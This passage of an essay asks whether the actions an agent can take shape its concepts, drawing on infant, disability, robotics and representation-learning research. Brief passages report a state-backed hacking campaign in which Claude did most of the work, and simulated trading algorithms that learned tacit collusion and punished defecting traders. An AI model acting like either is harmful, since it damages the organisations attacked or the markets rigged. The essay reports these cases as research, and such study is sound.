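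Stars are a harder case. People have used them to navigate and to time the harvest, which would explain some of our categories for them, but not why astronomers distinguish spiral galaxies from elliptical ones, since a distant galaxy's shape doesn't affect the outcome of any human action. Astronomers plausibly extended the concepts of mass and distance from objects they can handle, but they grouped galaxies by how they looked in photographs and kept the groups because they help to explain how galaxies form. The second premise is false of concepts like these galaxy types, which people keep to understand or predict things.

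### What else humans share

Humans have much more in common than their hands, and each of the other things they share could explain why they have similar concepts.

| What people share | How it could lead to shared concepts | People who differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of action | They need the same distinctions to predict what their actions will do | People born without hands |
| Senses | They notice the same differences | People born blind |
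| Interests | They care about the same effects | Specialists in different trades |
| Environment | The same features occur together around them | Inhabitants of different regions |
| Language | They learn ready-made categories from one another | Infants; speakers of other languages |

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a more ambitious version of the environmental explanation, in which the structure of the world leads many kinds of agent to the same concepts. Language is a different kind of alternative explanation. A child who learns the word "handle" may be acquiring a category that earlier generations formed because they had hands. The child would then have learned the concept through language, but the concept would exist because of those earlier generations' powers of action.

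An experimenter would ideally measure how much powers of action contribute by changing what people can do and keeping everything else the same. Most studies instead compare people or objects that already differ, so the other explanations remain possible to varying degrees.

### Sitting on chairs and sitting on furniture

The same object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people nearly always call it a chair. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, named this preferred level of generality the basic level and tested several explanations for it. One explanation was that basic categories are the most general ones whose members people handle in the same way.

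They gave 200 students the names of objects at different levels of generality and asked them to write down, in as much detail as possible, the muscle movements they make when using each object. Twenty students saw each name. A movement counted as common to a category if at least four of them described the same body part moving in the same way at the same point in the same activity. The table shows the results for some categories, with averages in the last two columns.

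| General category | Common movements for the general category | For basic categories within it (e.g. chair) | For narrower categories (e.g. kitchen chair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |
| Musical instrument | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |

People sit on most chairs in much the same way, but no single way of using furniture applies to furniture in general. Specifying the kind of chair adds almost nothing to the description of how people use it. The students had only imagined the movements, so Rosch and colleagues also had a class watch four people sit on a chair, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail. The class's descriptions were very similar to the imagined ones.

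This fits the idea that powers of action shape concepts, but the same level also stood out on measures unrelated to movement. People list more shared attributes for chairs than for furniture, and the outlines of chairs overlap more. When Rosch and colleagues averaged the outlines of two objects from the same basic category, people could name the result 78% of the time. These experiments did not vary people's power to act, and objects that people handle alike also tend to look alike. Tversky and Hemenway suggest in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* that this is because chairs have the same parts, which determine both how they look and how people use them.

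Rosch and colleagues themselves emphasise the environment. Feathers go with wings more often than fur does, and people's categories follow such correlations. But Rosch and colleagues add that the correlations available to a creature depend on its senses and its body. A dog has a better sense of smell than a person and can't sit on a chair as a person does, so the world has a different structure for the dog. Their view therefore combines three of the explanations in the table, and the experiments don't separate the three.

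Differences between people provide a little evidence. One participant had been an aircraft mechanic. Most of the others treated "airplane" as a single basic category, but he could list many more attributes and made quite different movements when working on different types of engine. He had worked on aircraft in ways the others had not, but he had also spent years looking at their undersides, so his case doesn't show whether his categories came from handling aircraft or from seeing them.

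Research on birdwatchers suggests that knowledge alone can change how people categorize things. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that dog and bird experts identified animals in their own field at a more specific level, such as "sparrow", as quickly as at the basic level, such as "bird". Birdwatchers have learned what to look and listen for, but they can't do anything to a bird that other people can't.

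*Categorization and Reasoning Among Tree Experts* (Medin, Lynch and colleagues, 1997) comes closer to comparing repertoires. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers sorted trees largely by physical features, though they weighted the features differently. Landscape workers sorted them by use, such as suitability for a particular kind of planting. But when they judged which trees would share an unfamiliar biological property, they didn't rely on those groups. They evidently had more than one way of dividing up the same trees and switched between them. The three professions also have different purposes, and anyone can plant a tree, so interests explain the results at least as well as powers of action do.

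### Infants with Velcro mittens

Three-month-old babies can't yet reliably reach for an object and pick it up. In the early 2000s, the psychologist Amy Needham and her colleagues gave them mittens covered in Velcro loops and toys covered in Velcro hooks, so a baby who swatted at a toy could lift it without grasping it. This is one of the few methods in which researchers give people a power of action instead of looking for people who already have it.

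Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action Experience Alters 3-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Others' Actions*, used the mittens with thirty babies. Half of them played with the mittens before watching an adult reach for one of two toys, and the other half watched first. The babies saw the same reach repeatedly until they lost interest. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions, and the adult reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new. Those who had already played with the mittens looked longer when the adult reached for the other toy, while those who had only watched showed no such difference. The first group apparently sorted reaches by their target instead of by the path of the arm.

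Because the order of the tasks was the only intended difference between the groups, shared language, interests and environment can't explain the result. What the babies saw might explain it, because those wearing the mittens also saw a mittened hand moving a toy. Gerson and Woodward (2014) tested this in *Learning From Their Own Actions* by having some babies use the mittens and others watch someone else use them. Only the babies who used the mittens later distinguished the reaches. But the benefit didn't carry over well to a new setting, so the babies seem to have learned something quite specific from a few minutes of practice.

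Other researchers have questioned what the mittens do. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed the original one and were especially critical of the claim that two weeks of training, at about ten minutes a day, helps babies to reach and grasp. An earlier study, *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, trained 24 babies with one type of mitten or the other for 16 days and compared them with 13 untrained babies. By the end, only the babies with non-sticky mittens touched the toy while looking at it significantly more often than the untrained babies did.

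Libertus (2020), in *Scaffolded reaching can encourage motor development*, accepted that the findings were inconsistent but thought the overall pattern still favoured an effect. Needham (2021) also defended the research in *Learning from sticky mittens*. Libertus then joined the critics for a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers committed to its plan in advance. In *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) reported no improvement in reaching or grasping among Swedish babies.

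These doubts mostly concern whether babies grasp better after they take the mittens off. The 2005 experiment needed only a temporary ability, so it isn't refuted if the mittens don't improve grasping in the long run. But the experiment was small, and the preregistered study shows that an effect that seemed well established in this field can fail to appear in a more careful test.

Babies may also understand something about causes before they can grasp objects. In *Origins of the Concepts Cause, Cost, and Goal in Prereaching Infants* (2019), Liu, Brooks and Spelke showed 152 three-month-olds a person reaching for an object, either directly or by an unnecessarily long route. When the object changed as soon as the person touched it, the babies looked longer at the inefficient reach. They didn't when a short gap and delay separated the reach from the change. None of these babies had been trained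 with mittens. They had seen adults act, and they had some powers of their own, such as kicking, sucking and crying, but they didn't need to be able to reach for things to be sensitive to what a reach causes.

### People born without hands

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Across eight experiments, these participants generally perceived, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as efficiently as other people. They should have had trouble if understanding an action requires having performed it. A popular theory in neuroscience made roughly this prediction, because it held that observers recognise an action by unconsciously imitating it in their own motor system.

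Vannuscorps and Caramazza later found an exception. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three people to the original five and compared all eight with 27 controls. In the first task, participants watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming an action, such as playing the guitar, until they recognised it. The people born without arms did not need longer clips than the controls.

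In the second task, the actor appeared only as twelve moving dots, one for each of the main joints and one for the head. The table gives the median number of actions of each type, out of 20, that participants recognised. It leaves out one person who had neither arms nor legs and did worse than the controls on both types.

| | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
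| Controls | 14 | 17 |

Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when they saw them performed as ordinary mimes. The seven therefore knew the actions but found them harder to recognise from very little information. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people who can imitate a movement use the imitation to keep it in mind while they work out what it is.

Tests that use words don't depend on seeing movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2019), in *Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations*, studied two people with severely reduced arms. One, a man, writes and eats with his feet but has never used a hammer or a saw. Both participants decided as quickly as possible whether French verbs named concrete actions, such as running, or abstract ones, such as hoping. They then said which of the concrete actions they had ever performed. The man had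 never performed 40 of them, and the other participant, a woman, had never performed 28.

Neither of them was unusually slow or inaccurate with verbs for those actions. To account for some verbs being harder for everyone, the comparison included 20 controls who had performed all the actions. An estimated 64% of the general population would show a larger advantage for the familiar verbs than the man did, and 33% a larger one than the woman did. With only two people, these estimates are very imprecise. The first could be anywhere from 27% to 92%, and the second from 4% to 75%. The task was also easy, since someone can know that shovelling is a concrete action without knowing much about how it's done.

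Other studies have found more of an effect. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people whether a pictured hand was a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands or people who had lost one later. The amputees had once been able to use both hands, and many can still feel themselves moving a phantom hand. In a similar comparison, *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people who had lost the use of their legs could still recognise the sounds of leg actions as well as anyone else, although earlier studies had found that such patients were worse at judging movement from dots.

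All of this research involves people who actually lack a power of action, which makes it more informative than research on chairs. But researchers didn't assign the difference, and these people may have compensated for it. For example, some people with facial paralysis from birth recognise expressions normally. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises the possibility that they developed unusually efficient vision because they couldn't rely on imitation.

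A more important limitation for the argument about concepts is that someone born without hands grows up among people who have them, speaks their language and lives in houses full of objects made for hands. They therefore have good reason to learn what a handle is. They can also ask someone else to turn it, so other people make up for part of what they can't do themselves. And they can often do the same thing in another way. The man who writes with his foot can produce the same letters as someone who writes by hand. Different movements can require the same distinctions, as with the agents that could either copy or swap bits.

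Such people also inherit a brain that evolved in ancestors with hands. If the evolution of hands explains some human concepts, a person born without hands could still have those concepts. The experiments therefore show that a person can have ordinary concepts of hand actions without ever having been able to perform them, but they can't show what concepts a whole species or society without hands would have.

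The same reasoning applies to the senses. Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that people born blind acquire largely typical concepts of objects and actions. Vision may still contribute to the concepts humans share, because a person can usually do without any one source of a concept when others are available.

### Do people look for control when they learn about causes?

The second premise says that people have concepts because concepts help them control things. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has made a related proposal about causal learning in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024). She borrows the idea of empowerment from research on artificial agents, where it measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. If A is the agent's action and O the outcome, then

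empowerment = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions.

If a toy has four buttons that each light a different lamp, a child who presses them equally often has an empowerment of 2 bits. If every button lights the same lamp, the outcome is predictable but the child can't vary it, so empowerment is zero. It is also zero if the lamps light up at random, because the outcomes vary but not in response to the child. High empowerment requires outcomes that are both varied and controllable. Gopnik argues that an agent seeking empowerment will learn accurate causal models, and that these models will in turn increase its empowerment.

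In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) found that children and adults were sensitive to how controllable and how variable the outcomes were when choosing how to intervene. The experiment varies what people's actions achieve, which is closer to the argument's concern than a mere correlate would be. But it concerns which causes people look for and which actions they choose. Someone could care a great deal about control and still group objects by how they look or what other people call them.

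Very young children don't automatically connect prediction with control. In *Just Do It?* (2010), Bonawitz, Gopnik and colleagues showed young children one event that reliably came before another. Two-year-olds learned to expect the second event but, unlike children of about four, didn't try to produce it by bringing about the first. The two-year-olds succeeded if a person started the sequence, the objects touched each other, or the experimenter described the events in causal language. The first condition supports the agency view, since seeing someone act helped the children treat a regularity as something they could use. The other two show that physical contact and language can have the same effect.

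A more direct test would let two groups of people act on the same unfamiliar objects in different ways, train both groups to produce the same result and then ask them to sort the objects. If both groups had equal time to look at the objects and learned the same names for them, but still sorted them differently, the most likely reason would be the difference in what they could do. None of the experiments above does this. The mittens experiment comes closest because it gave some babies a new way to act on objects, but the babies were too young for a sorting task.

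### Language models and the human body

Unlike human participants, large language models seem to know human language without having human powers of action, because they learn mainly from text and have no hands. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared such models with people in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate about 4,400 words and compared the answers with ratings from two surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500.

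Some ratings concerned qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others concerned the senses, such as how strongly people experience what the word names by smell or touch. A third set concerned movement, such as how much people experience what the word names through actions of the hand, foot or mouth. The models agreed with people most on the first set, less on the senses and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on ratings related to vision.

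This pattern fits the idea that some knowledge of action comes only from acting. It also suggests that language can't fully make up for a missing body, so talking to each other may not fully explain why people have the same concepts. But the models lack touch, smell and any experience of having a body, as well as human powers of action, and the study didn't give any of them a new ability to act. The benefit of images is evidence about the role of the senses. People may also seldom write about which muscles they use, in which case a model trained on more text of the same kind would do better. The models tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations old.

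The ratings also don't show how a model would divide up the world for its own purposes. A model asked how much people use their feet when dancing has to predict a fact about humans. It could do so correctly without needing the category "things done with the feet" itself, and a model that answers wrongly might still sort chairs from tables exactly as people do. To isolate the effect of powers of action, researchers would need agents with the same senses, goals and training that can do different things. They can't raise children that way, but they can build robots and simulated agents that differ only in the actions they can take.

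## What do artificial agents with different actions learn?

Given a robot's actions, researchers can prove which distinctions it needs. The clearest result of this kind concerns planning.

### The symbols a planner needs

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014), in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, asked which symbols a robot needs to plan with a given set of skills. A skill is a packaged routine such as "open the cupboard". A symbol is a name for a set of microstates, with a test for whether the current microstate is in that set. For example, "at the table" covers every microstate in which the robot is close enough to the table.

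Two facts about a skill matter for planning. Its precondition is the set of states in which it can run. Its image, for a given set of starting states, is the set of states in which it might end. Suppose a robot starts somewhere in a set Z₀ and plans to use skill o₁ and then skill o₂. It can be certain of running o₁ only if every state in Z₀ is in the precondition of o₁. Let Z₁ be the set of states in which o₁ might then leave it. It can be certain of running o₂ only if every state in Z₁ is in the precondition of o₂. A plan of n skills is certain to run if and only if

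Z₀ ⊆ Pre(o₁), Z₁ ⊆ Pre(o₂), …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Pre(oₙ), where Zⱼ = Im(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ)

A robot that can represent preconditions and work out images therefore has all it needs to check any plan, which is the sufficiency half of the theorem.

The claim that preconditions and images are necessary needs more care. Any other correct test must give the same answers as this one, but in a particular environment a shortcut might give them too. If every skill set a row of lights showing which skills could run next, the robot could just read the lights. Konidaris and colleagues reply that for any such shortcut, someone could construct an environment in which it fails. Preconditions and images are therefore necessary for a method that has to work in every environment, though a robot that never leaves one room might manage without them.

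They conclude that an agent's environment and actions completely determine the symbols it needs. The actions include its goals, because the proof treats a goal as an extra skill that can run only in states that satisfy the goal. Two robots with the same skills but different goals may therefore need different symbols.

The actions also limit which goals a robot can plan for. Many skills end in roughly the same set of states wherever they start, so the robot can use this one set, called the skill's effects, in place of the image. If all its skills are like this, the robot can guarantee reaching a goal only if the goal includes every state in at least one skill's effects. A robot whose only heating skill leaves a room somewhere between 18°C and 24°C can plan for "between 15°C and 25°C" but not for "21°C".

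### Adding one skill

The longer *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), by the same three researchers, gives a procedure for building a robot's vocabulary. The procedure first puts low-level quantities in the same group if exactly the same skills change them. It then makes symbols for the values that the skills give each group.

Suppose a robot can control a lamp and an electric heater only through a mains switch that turns both on or both off. The same skills change both, so the procedure treats them as one group. Now suppose the robot learns to press a button that turns off only the heater. This skill changes the heater but not the lamp, so the procedure has to separate them.

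| | Mains switch only | Mains switch and heater button |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of quantities | Lamp with heater | Lamp; heater |
| Symbols | Both on; both off | Lamp on; lamp off; heater on; heater off |

The old vocabulary has no symbol for the state the button produces, in which the lamp is on and the heater is off. This matters if the robot can read a label only when the lamp is on and can pack away the heater only when the heater is off. With the new symbols, it can check that every step of the plan "turn on the mains, press the button, read the label, pack the heater" will work. The new symbols refine the old ones, since the old "both on" is "lamp on" and "heater on" together.

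A remote control for the mains switch would add no new symbols, because it would set the same quantities to the same values and the procedure discards duplicates. A new skill adds to what the robot must represent only if it changes a new combination of quantities, leaves them in new states or can run under new conditions.

In an example from the 2014 paper, the same robot in the same room needs different symbols depending on its skills. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, it needs symbols like "at the left wall". If they make it follow a wall until it reaches a corner, it needs symbols like "in the lower left corner". These partitions cross-cut, because the first separates the middle of the left wall from the middle of the right wall, while the second groups both as "not in a corner". The second also separates corners that the first groups together.

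The robot has the same motors in both cases, but its movements are grouped into different skills. An AI system with exactly the same physical abilities as a person might therefore still need different symbols if it had learned different routines.

### Three demonstrations

Konidaris and colleagues first demonstrated their procedure in a simulated playroom, described by 33 continuous quantities, where an agent could move an eye, a hand and a marker over various objects. To make a monkey cry out, the agent had to turn on music, switch off the light and throw a ball at a bell. The researchers worked out the preconditions and effects of the agent's skills by hand. Their procedure turned the 20 skills into 20 symbols, and a standard planner then took less than three milliseconds to find a plan for making the monkey cry out.

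In the second, an agent learned its symbols from 4,000 skill executions in a treasure-hunting computer game. It could then plan the whole trip, at least 42 skills long, in less than a fifth of a second. Some of its rules were too general. For example, it learned it could climb down a ladder from anywhere high enough, including places filled with concrete.

The third used a real two-armed robot called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A bright light in the cupboard could blind its sensors, and the open cupboard door blocked access to the light switch. Konidaris and colleagues found that after 167 skill executions, the robot had learned symbols that people can easily read as "cupboard open", "switch up" and "holding the bottle". It used them to plan, turning off the light before opening the cupboard and opening both containers before picking up the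 bottle. An error in how it compressed its sensor data also led it to learn, wrongly, that driving to the cupboard had about a 4% chance of flipping the switch.

The robot had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". It didn't need one, because the bottle could only be in the cupboard, the cooler or the gripper, and it had symbols for the other two. Someone who searched the robot's vocabulary for this human concept wouldn't find it, even though the robot could always tell whether it applied, so the lack of a symbol is weak evidence that a system can't make a distinction.

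These symbols look familiar partly because people wrote the skills. A robot taught to open cupboards needs to tell open cupboards from closed ones. Each demonstration also used only one set of skills, so the comparison between two sets relies on the theorem and the drawing of the room with walls and corners.

The theorem is also about what planning requires, but a trained neural network may not plan in this way. A network that has learned to react to camera images could succeed at familiar tasks while lacking distinctions it would need to check an unfamiliar plan. It could also keep many distinctions that no plan requires. Researchers therefore have to train a network and examine it to find out what it has learned.

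### Learning what an agent can control

A robot's camera records much that the robot can't affect, such as leaves moving outside a window. From about 2021, several researchers developed methods to learn only the part of the state that an agent controls. Efroni and colleagues' *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) showed that many existing learning algorithms fail when observations contain this kind of noise. Their algorithm filters it out, and is guaranteed to work when actions have nearly predictable results.

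Lamb and colleagues' *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) then introduced a simpler version. A network receives two observations several steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took between them. The robot's position helps with this, but the leaves don't. Because the network could also succeed by keeping the complete camera images, the method limits how much information it can keep. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) found cases in which this method fails. For example, if the system moves through its states in a regular cycle, predicting actions isn't enough to learn a suitable representation, however far apart the observations are. The paper proposes training the network to predict its own next state as well.

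These methods meet only some of an agent's needs because they treat whatever the agent can't control as irrelevant to what it can. The leaves are irrelevant, but a farmer can't control the seasons, and they still affect the crops.

The guarantees also depend on how the agent behaved while collecting its data. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) point out that the earlier methods need data from an agent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the noise. They show that an agent that maximises its empowerment, the measure of control that Gopnik applied to children, can come to behave this way by itself. Under idealised assumptions, it also learns to ignore features that don't affect control.

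One of their theorems applies to differences between bodies. Suppose button A makes a character jump and button B makes it crouch in one version of a game, and the buttons are swapped in another. The agent can bring about the same outcomes in both versions, so it represents the two versions in the same way. More generally, it groups two states together if each action in one has a counterpart in the other with the same results. Differences in motors or controls therefore change these groups only if they change what the agent can bring about.

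The same agent can also group states by how it could have reached them. Suppose it stands by a door that chance has left either locked or open. The same behaviour leads to both states, so this second grouping puts them together. The first grouping separates them because the agent has more options when the door is open. The reverse happens with two places that have similar futures but are reached by different routes, which the first grouping puts together and the second separates. Each grouping therefore joins states that the other separates, even though both belong to one agent with one repertoire of actions. Anyone comparing an AI system's categories with human ones would have to decide which grouping to compare.

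Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, come closest to an experiment on the effect of actions. They trained a network on pairs of images with the action that led from one to the other. An encoder compresses each image into 64 numbers, a second part predicts the next set of numbers from the current set and the action, and a third works out the action from the two sets. The training minimises

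L = L_fwd + λ L_inv

where L_fwd is the error in predicting the next state, L_inv is the error in recovering the action, and λ sets how much the second error counts. Without the second term, the encoder could make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same 64 numbers.

The images showed coloured dots on a white background, and Ivashkov and colleagues varied which dots the actions moved. They then measured how many independent dimensions the encoder used.

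| Dots in the image | What the actions move | Coordinates of all the dots | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Each dot separately | 4 | 4 |
| Two | Both dots together | 4 | 2 |
| Two | One dot; the other moves at random | 4 | 2 |
| Five | Two dots separately and a pair together; the fifth moves at random | 10 | 6 |

The first three rows use the same kind of images and an encoder with the same capacity, but the information the encoder keeps depends on what the actions control. This is good evidence that actions can shape a learned representation, but not that they usually do, because the training explicitly rewarded the network for keeping information about actions.

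The number of dimensions also doesn't show which distinctions the encoder kept. For example, an agent that could move only a red dot and an agent that could move only a blue one would both use two dimensions, but neither could work out where the other's dot was from its own representation. Ivashkov and colleagues didn't compare what the representations contained in this way.

Work on real robots has similar limits. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) compared how two representations encode changes in a scene, one designed for robot control and the other for compressing video. In the robot-control representation, changes that lay close together more often came from commands to move the arm in the same direction. Both representations encoded the same movements, so the comparison did not vary what the robot could do.

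Other researchers train one model on robots with different bodies. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics 1.5 describes a model that controls two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. After learning some tasks on only one of these robots, the model could also do them on the others. The theorem about swapped buttons would lead us to expect this, since all three robots can grasp and move objects. But success at a task doesn't show how the model groups states, and robots that can do much the same things are a poor test of what happens when powers differ.

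### New powers or faster ones?

The heater button example suggests judging current AI systems by whether they can take new kinds of action or only make existing ones easier. A system needs new causal distinctions in the first case but may not in the second. Examples from biology, computer security and finance show how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart.

*De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins* (Vázquez Torres et al., 2025) describes small proteins, designed with a generative AI model, that bind to toxins from cobras and their relatives and protected mice from lethal doses. The molecules were new, but doctors have long blocked snake toxins with antibodies from immunised animals, so the old category still works for someone who cares only whether the toxin is blocked. Designing the proteins gives finer control over which part of the toxin they bind to, which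 could eventually split a category such as "antivenom". In this study, though, people chose the targets and did the testing, so the control belonged to people using the model as a tool.

In the digital case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Skilled people could have taken each step, so only the speed and coordination were new.

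Greater speed can still give an agent a new ability when something else is changing at the same time. Suppose a company repairs a security flaw within a day of learning about it. An attacker who needs an hour to exploit the flaw can get in before the repair, but one who needs a week is always too late. The faster attacker's routine ends in a state that the slower one's never reaches, and by the planning theorem, that difference can be enough to require a new symbol.

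Trading algorithms offer an example of better coordination. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated financial markets in which learning algorithms placed orders. The algorithms earned more than competition should have allowed, without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some markets, they learned to punish traders that stopped coordinating. In others, a shared learning bias made them all avoid aggressive trading. Human traders could have placed the same orders. Even so, the result does not fit neatly into the human category of collusion, because people usually think of collusion as an agreement, and here its typical effect on profits appeared without one.

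These three studies show what AI systems can change, but none examined which variables the systems used internally. In all three, people with tools could already produce the same general type of effect. The clearest differences are in precision, speed and coordination.

### Chess without a difference in powers

Chess shows that an AI system can develop unfamiliar concepts even when it has only the actions available to humans. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself for about four hours. As Konidaris notes, people gave it an abstract description of the board and a list of the legal moves. It therefore had the same moves as a human player and the same aim of winning.

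Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not have. They looked for patterns that distinguished its internal activity on lines of play it preferred from its activity on worse alternatives. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from examples and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

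Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new positions of the same kind. There were only four players, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what the program learned.

AlphaZero and the grandmasters have the same moves available, so the difference between them can't come from what each can do on the board. It might come from the enormous number of games AlphaZero played, from its ability to examine thousands of positions a second, or from never having read a chess book. AlphaZero may also use the shared moves with different frequencies, which alone can change which distinctions are worth keeping, as the example of the agent with two bits of memory showed. Unfamiliar concepts in an AI system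 are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that differences in available actions produced them.

### A test that would isolate the cause

Researchers could test whether the actions available to agents affect the partitions they learn by training two groups that differ only in those actions. Both groups would have the same environment, the same effect to predict or control, and networks of the same size. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this and compares the resulting partitions. The dot experiments vary the actions but count dimensions instead of comparing partitions, and the work on AlphaZero compares concepts but keeps the actions the same.

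The comparison needs a measure of how much of one partition another preserves. If U and V are two partitions of the same microstates, one possibility is

share of U preserved by V = I(U; V) / H(U)

where H(U) is the uncertainty about a microstate's group in U and I(U; V) is how much of it knowing the group in V removes, as in the formula for empowerment. The share is 1 if V refines U and 0 if V gives no information about U. In the three-bit world, the partition by x₁ and x₃ preserves half of the partition by x₁ and x₂. The partition into all eight microstates preserves the whole of it, but the reverse share is only two thirds. Measuring both directions therefore distinguishes refinement, where one share is 1, from cross-cutting, where both are lower.

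The result depends on how often each microstate occurs in the sample. A distinction that matters only in rare states will hardly affect the share, even if those states are important. Researchers would need to use the same sample for both groups and include states that only the more powerful agents can produce.

Agents with different actions also see different things, as the babies in mittens did. Some agents should therefore learn from recordings of another group's experience without being able to use that group's extra actions. If they develop the same categories as that group, the categories probably come from experience rather than the ability to act.

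Two networks can also differ by accident, because training starts from random values. Each group therefore needs many agents, so that researchers can check whether agents with different actions differ more than agents with the same actions. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller networks would also help, because the formal results predict that capacity matters. Agents with extra actions should refine the others' categories when they have plenty of capacity, but may cut across them when they have limited capacity and use the new actions often.

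All this requires a way to read a network's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory for doing so, using the same idea as Beckers and Halpern of matching interventions at two levels. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with variables that people understand and tests whether the network works the same way. The main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal activity from one run into another.

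Suppose a network predicts whether the robot in the room with the heater can read the label, and a researcher thinks one part of its activity encodes whether the lamp is on. The researcher runs the network on a room with the lamp on, then on one with the lamp off. If the researcher is right, copying that part of the activity from the second run into the first should change the prediction from "can read" to "can't read". Copying it between runs on two rooms that differ only in the heater should not change the prediction. The share of swaps that give the expected result measures how well the proposed variable fits. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and alter every number inside a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather, an economy or a brain.

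A concept usually doesn't correspond to a single artificial neuron, so researchers first apply a mapping that converts the network's activity into candidate variables. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the original activity values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that, without this restriction, a sufficiently flexible mapping can make any network fit any algorithm perfectly.

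They also demonstrated it on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models couldn't do this, yet with flexible mappings the swaps gave the predicted result every time, because the mapping supplied the structure that the networks lacked.

In a comparison of partitions, a flexible enough mapping could therefore find human categories in every agent, whatever its actions, while a strictly linear one could miss categories that an agent really has. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks. A partial safeguard would be to fix the mapping's complexity in advance and use the same complexity for both groups and for untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect fit,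 so the complexity needed to find a category might be a better measure than whether some mapping can find it.

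## Do more capable agents converge on the same concepts?

Differences in what agents can manipulate would matter less if capable agents ended up with the same concepts wherever they started. An AI system and a person might begin with different variables and both arrive at the concepts of temperature, pressure and solid objects, because these describe the world better than the alternatives.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

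The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the best-known version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* states it as two claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system is much simpler than the system itself, and human concepts are typically summaries of that information. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries.

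*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay skeptical of parts of the idea, illustrates the first part with an apple. A description of the apple down to its atoms has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary separately). Someone trying to catch the apple needs to know only a few, such as its position and momentum.

Wentworth argues that something like the first part must often be true for science to work as it does. If an experiment's result depended on the position of every atom in the next building, no laboratory could reproduce another's results. But the world could have simple summaries that some minds don't use, so the second part needs a separate argument.

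### Pressure and the position of one molecule

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) is a conversation between Soto and Wentworth about whether natural abstractions depend on an agent's goals. Soto begins with the example of a gas, whose pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule would seem to have no use for pressure. Microstates with the same pressure can differ in the molecule's position, and vice versa.

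Wentworth replies that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for someone who wants to predict the position of a single molecule. Collisions amplify tiny differences between microstates, so a measurement of ordinary precision soon becomes useless for predicting where the molecule is. After a short time, the best available prediction comes from those three quantities, and it is little more than that the molecule is somewhere in the container. He allows an exception for someone who cares only about, say, the tenth digit of the molecule's position. This person needs no summary, because no feasible observation helps to predict that digit.

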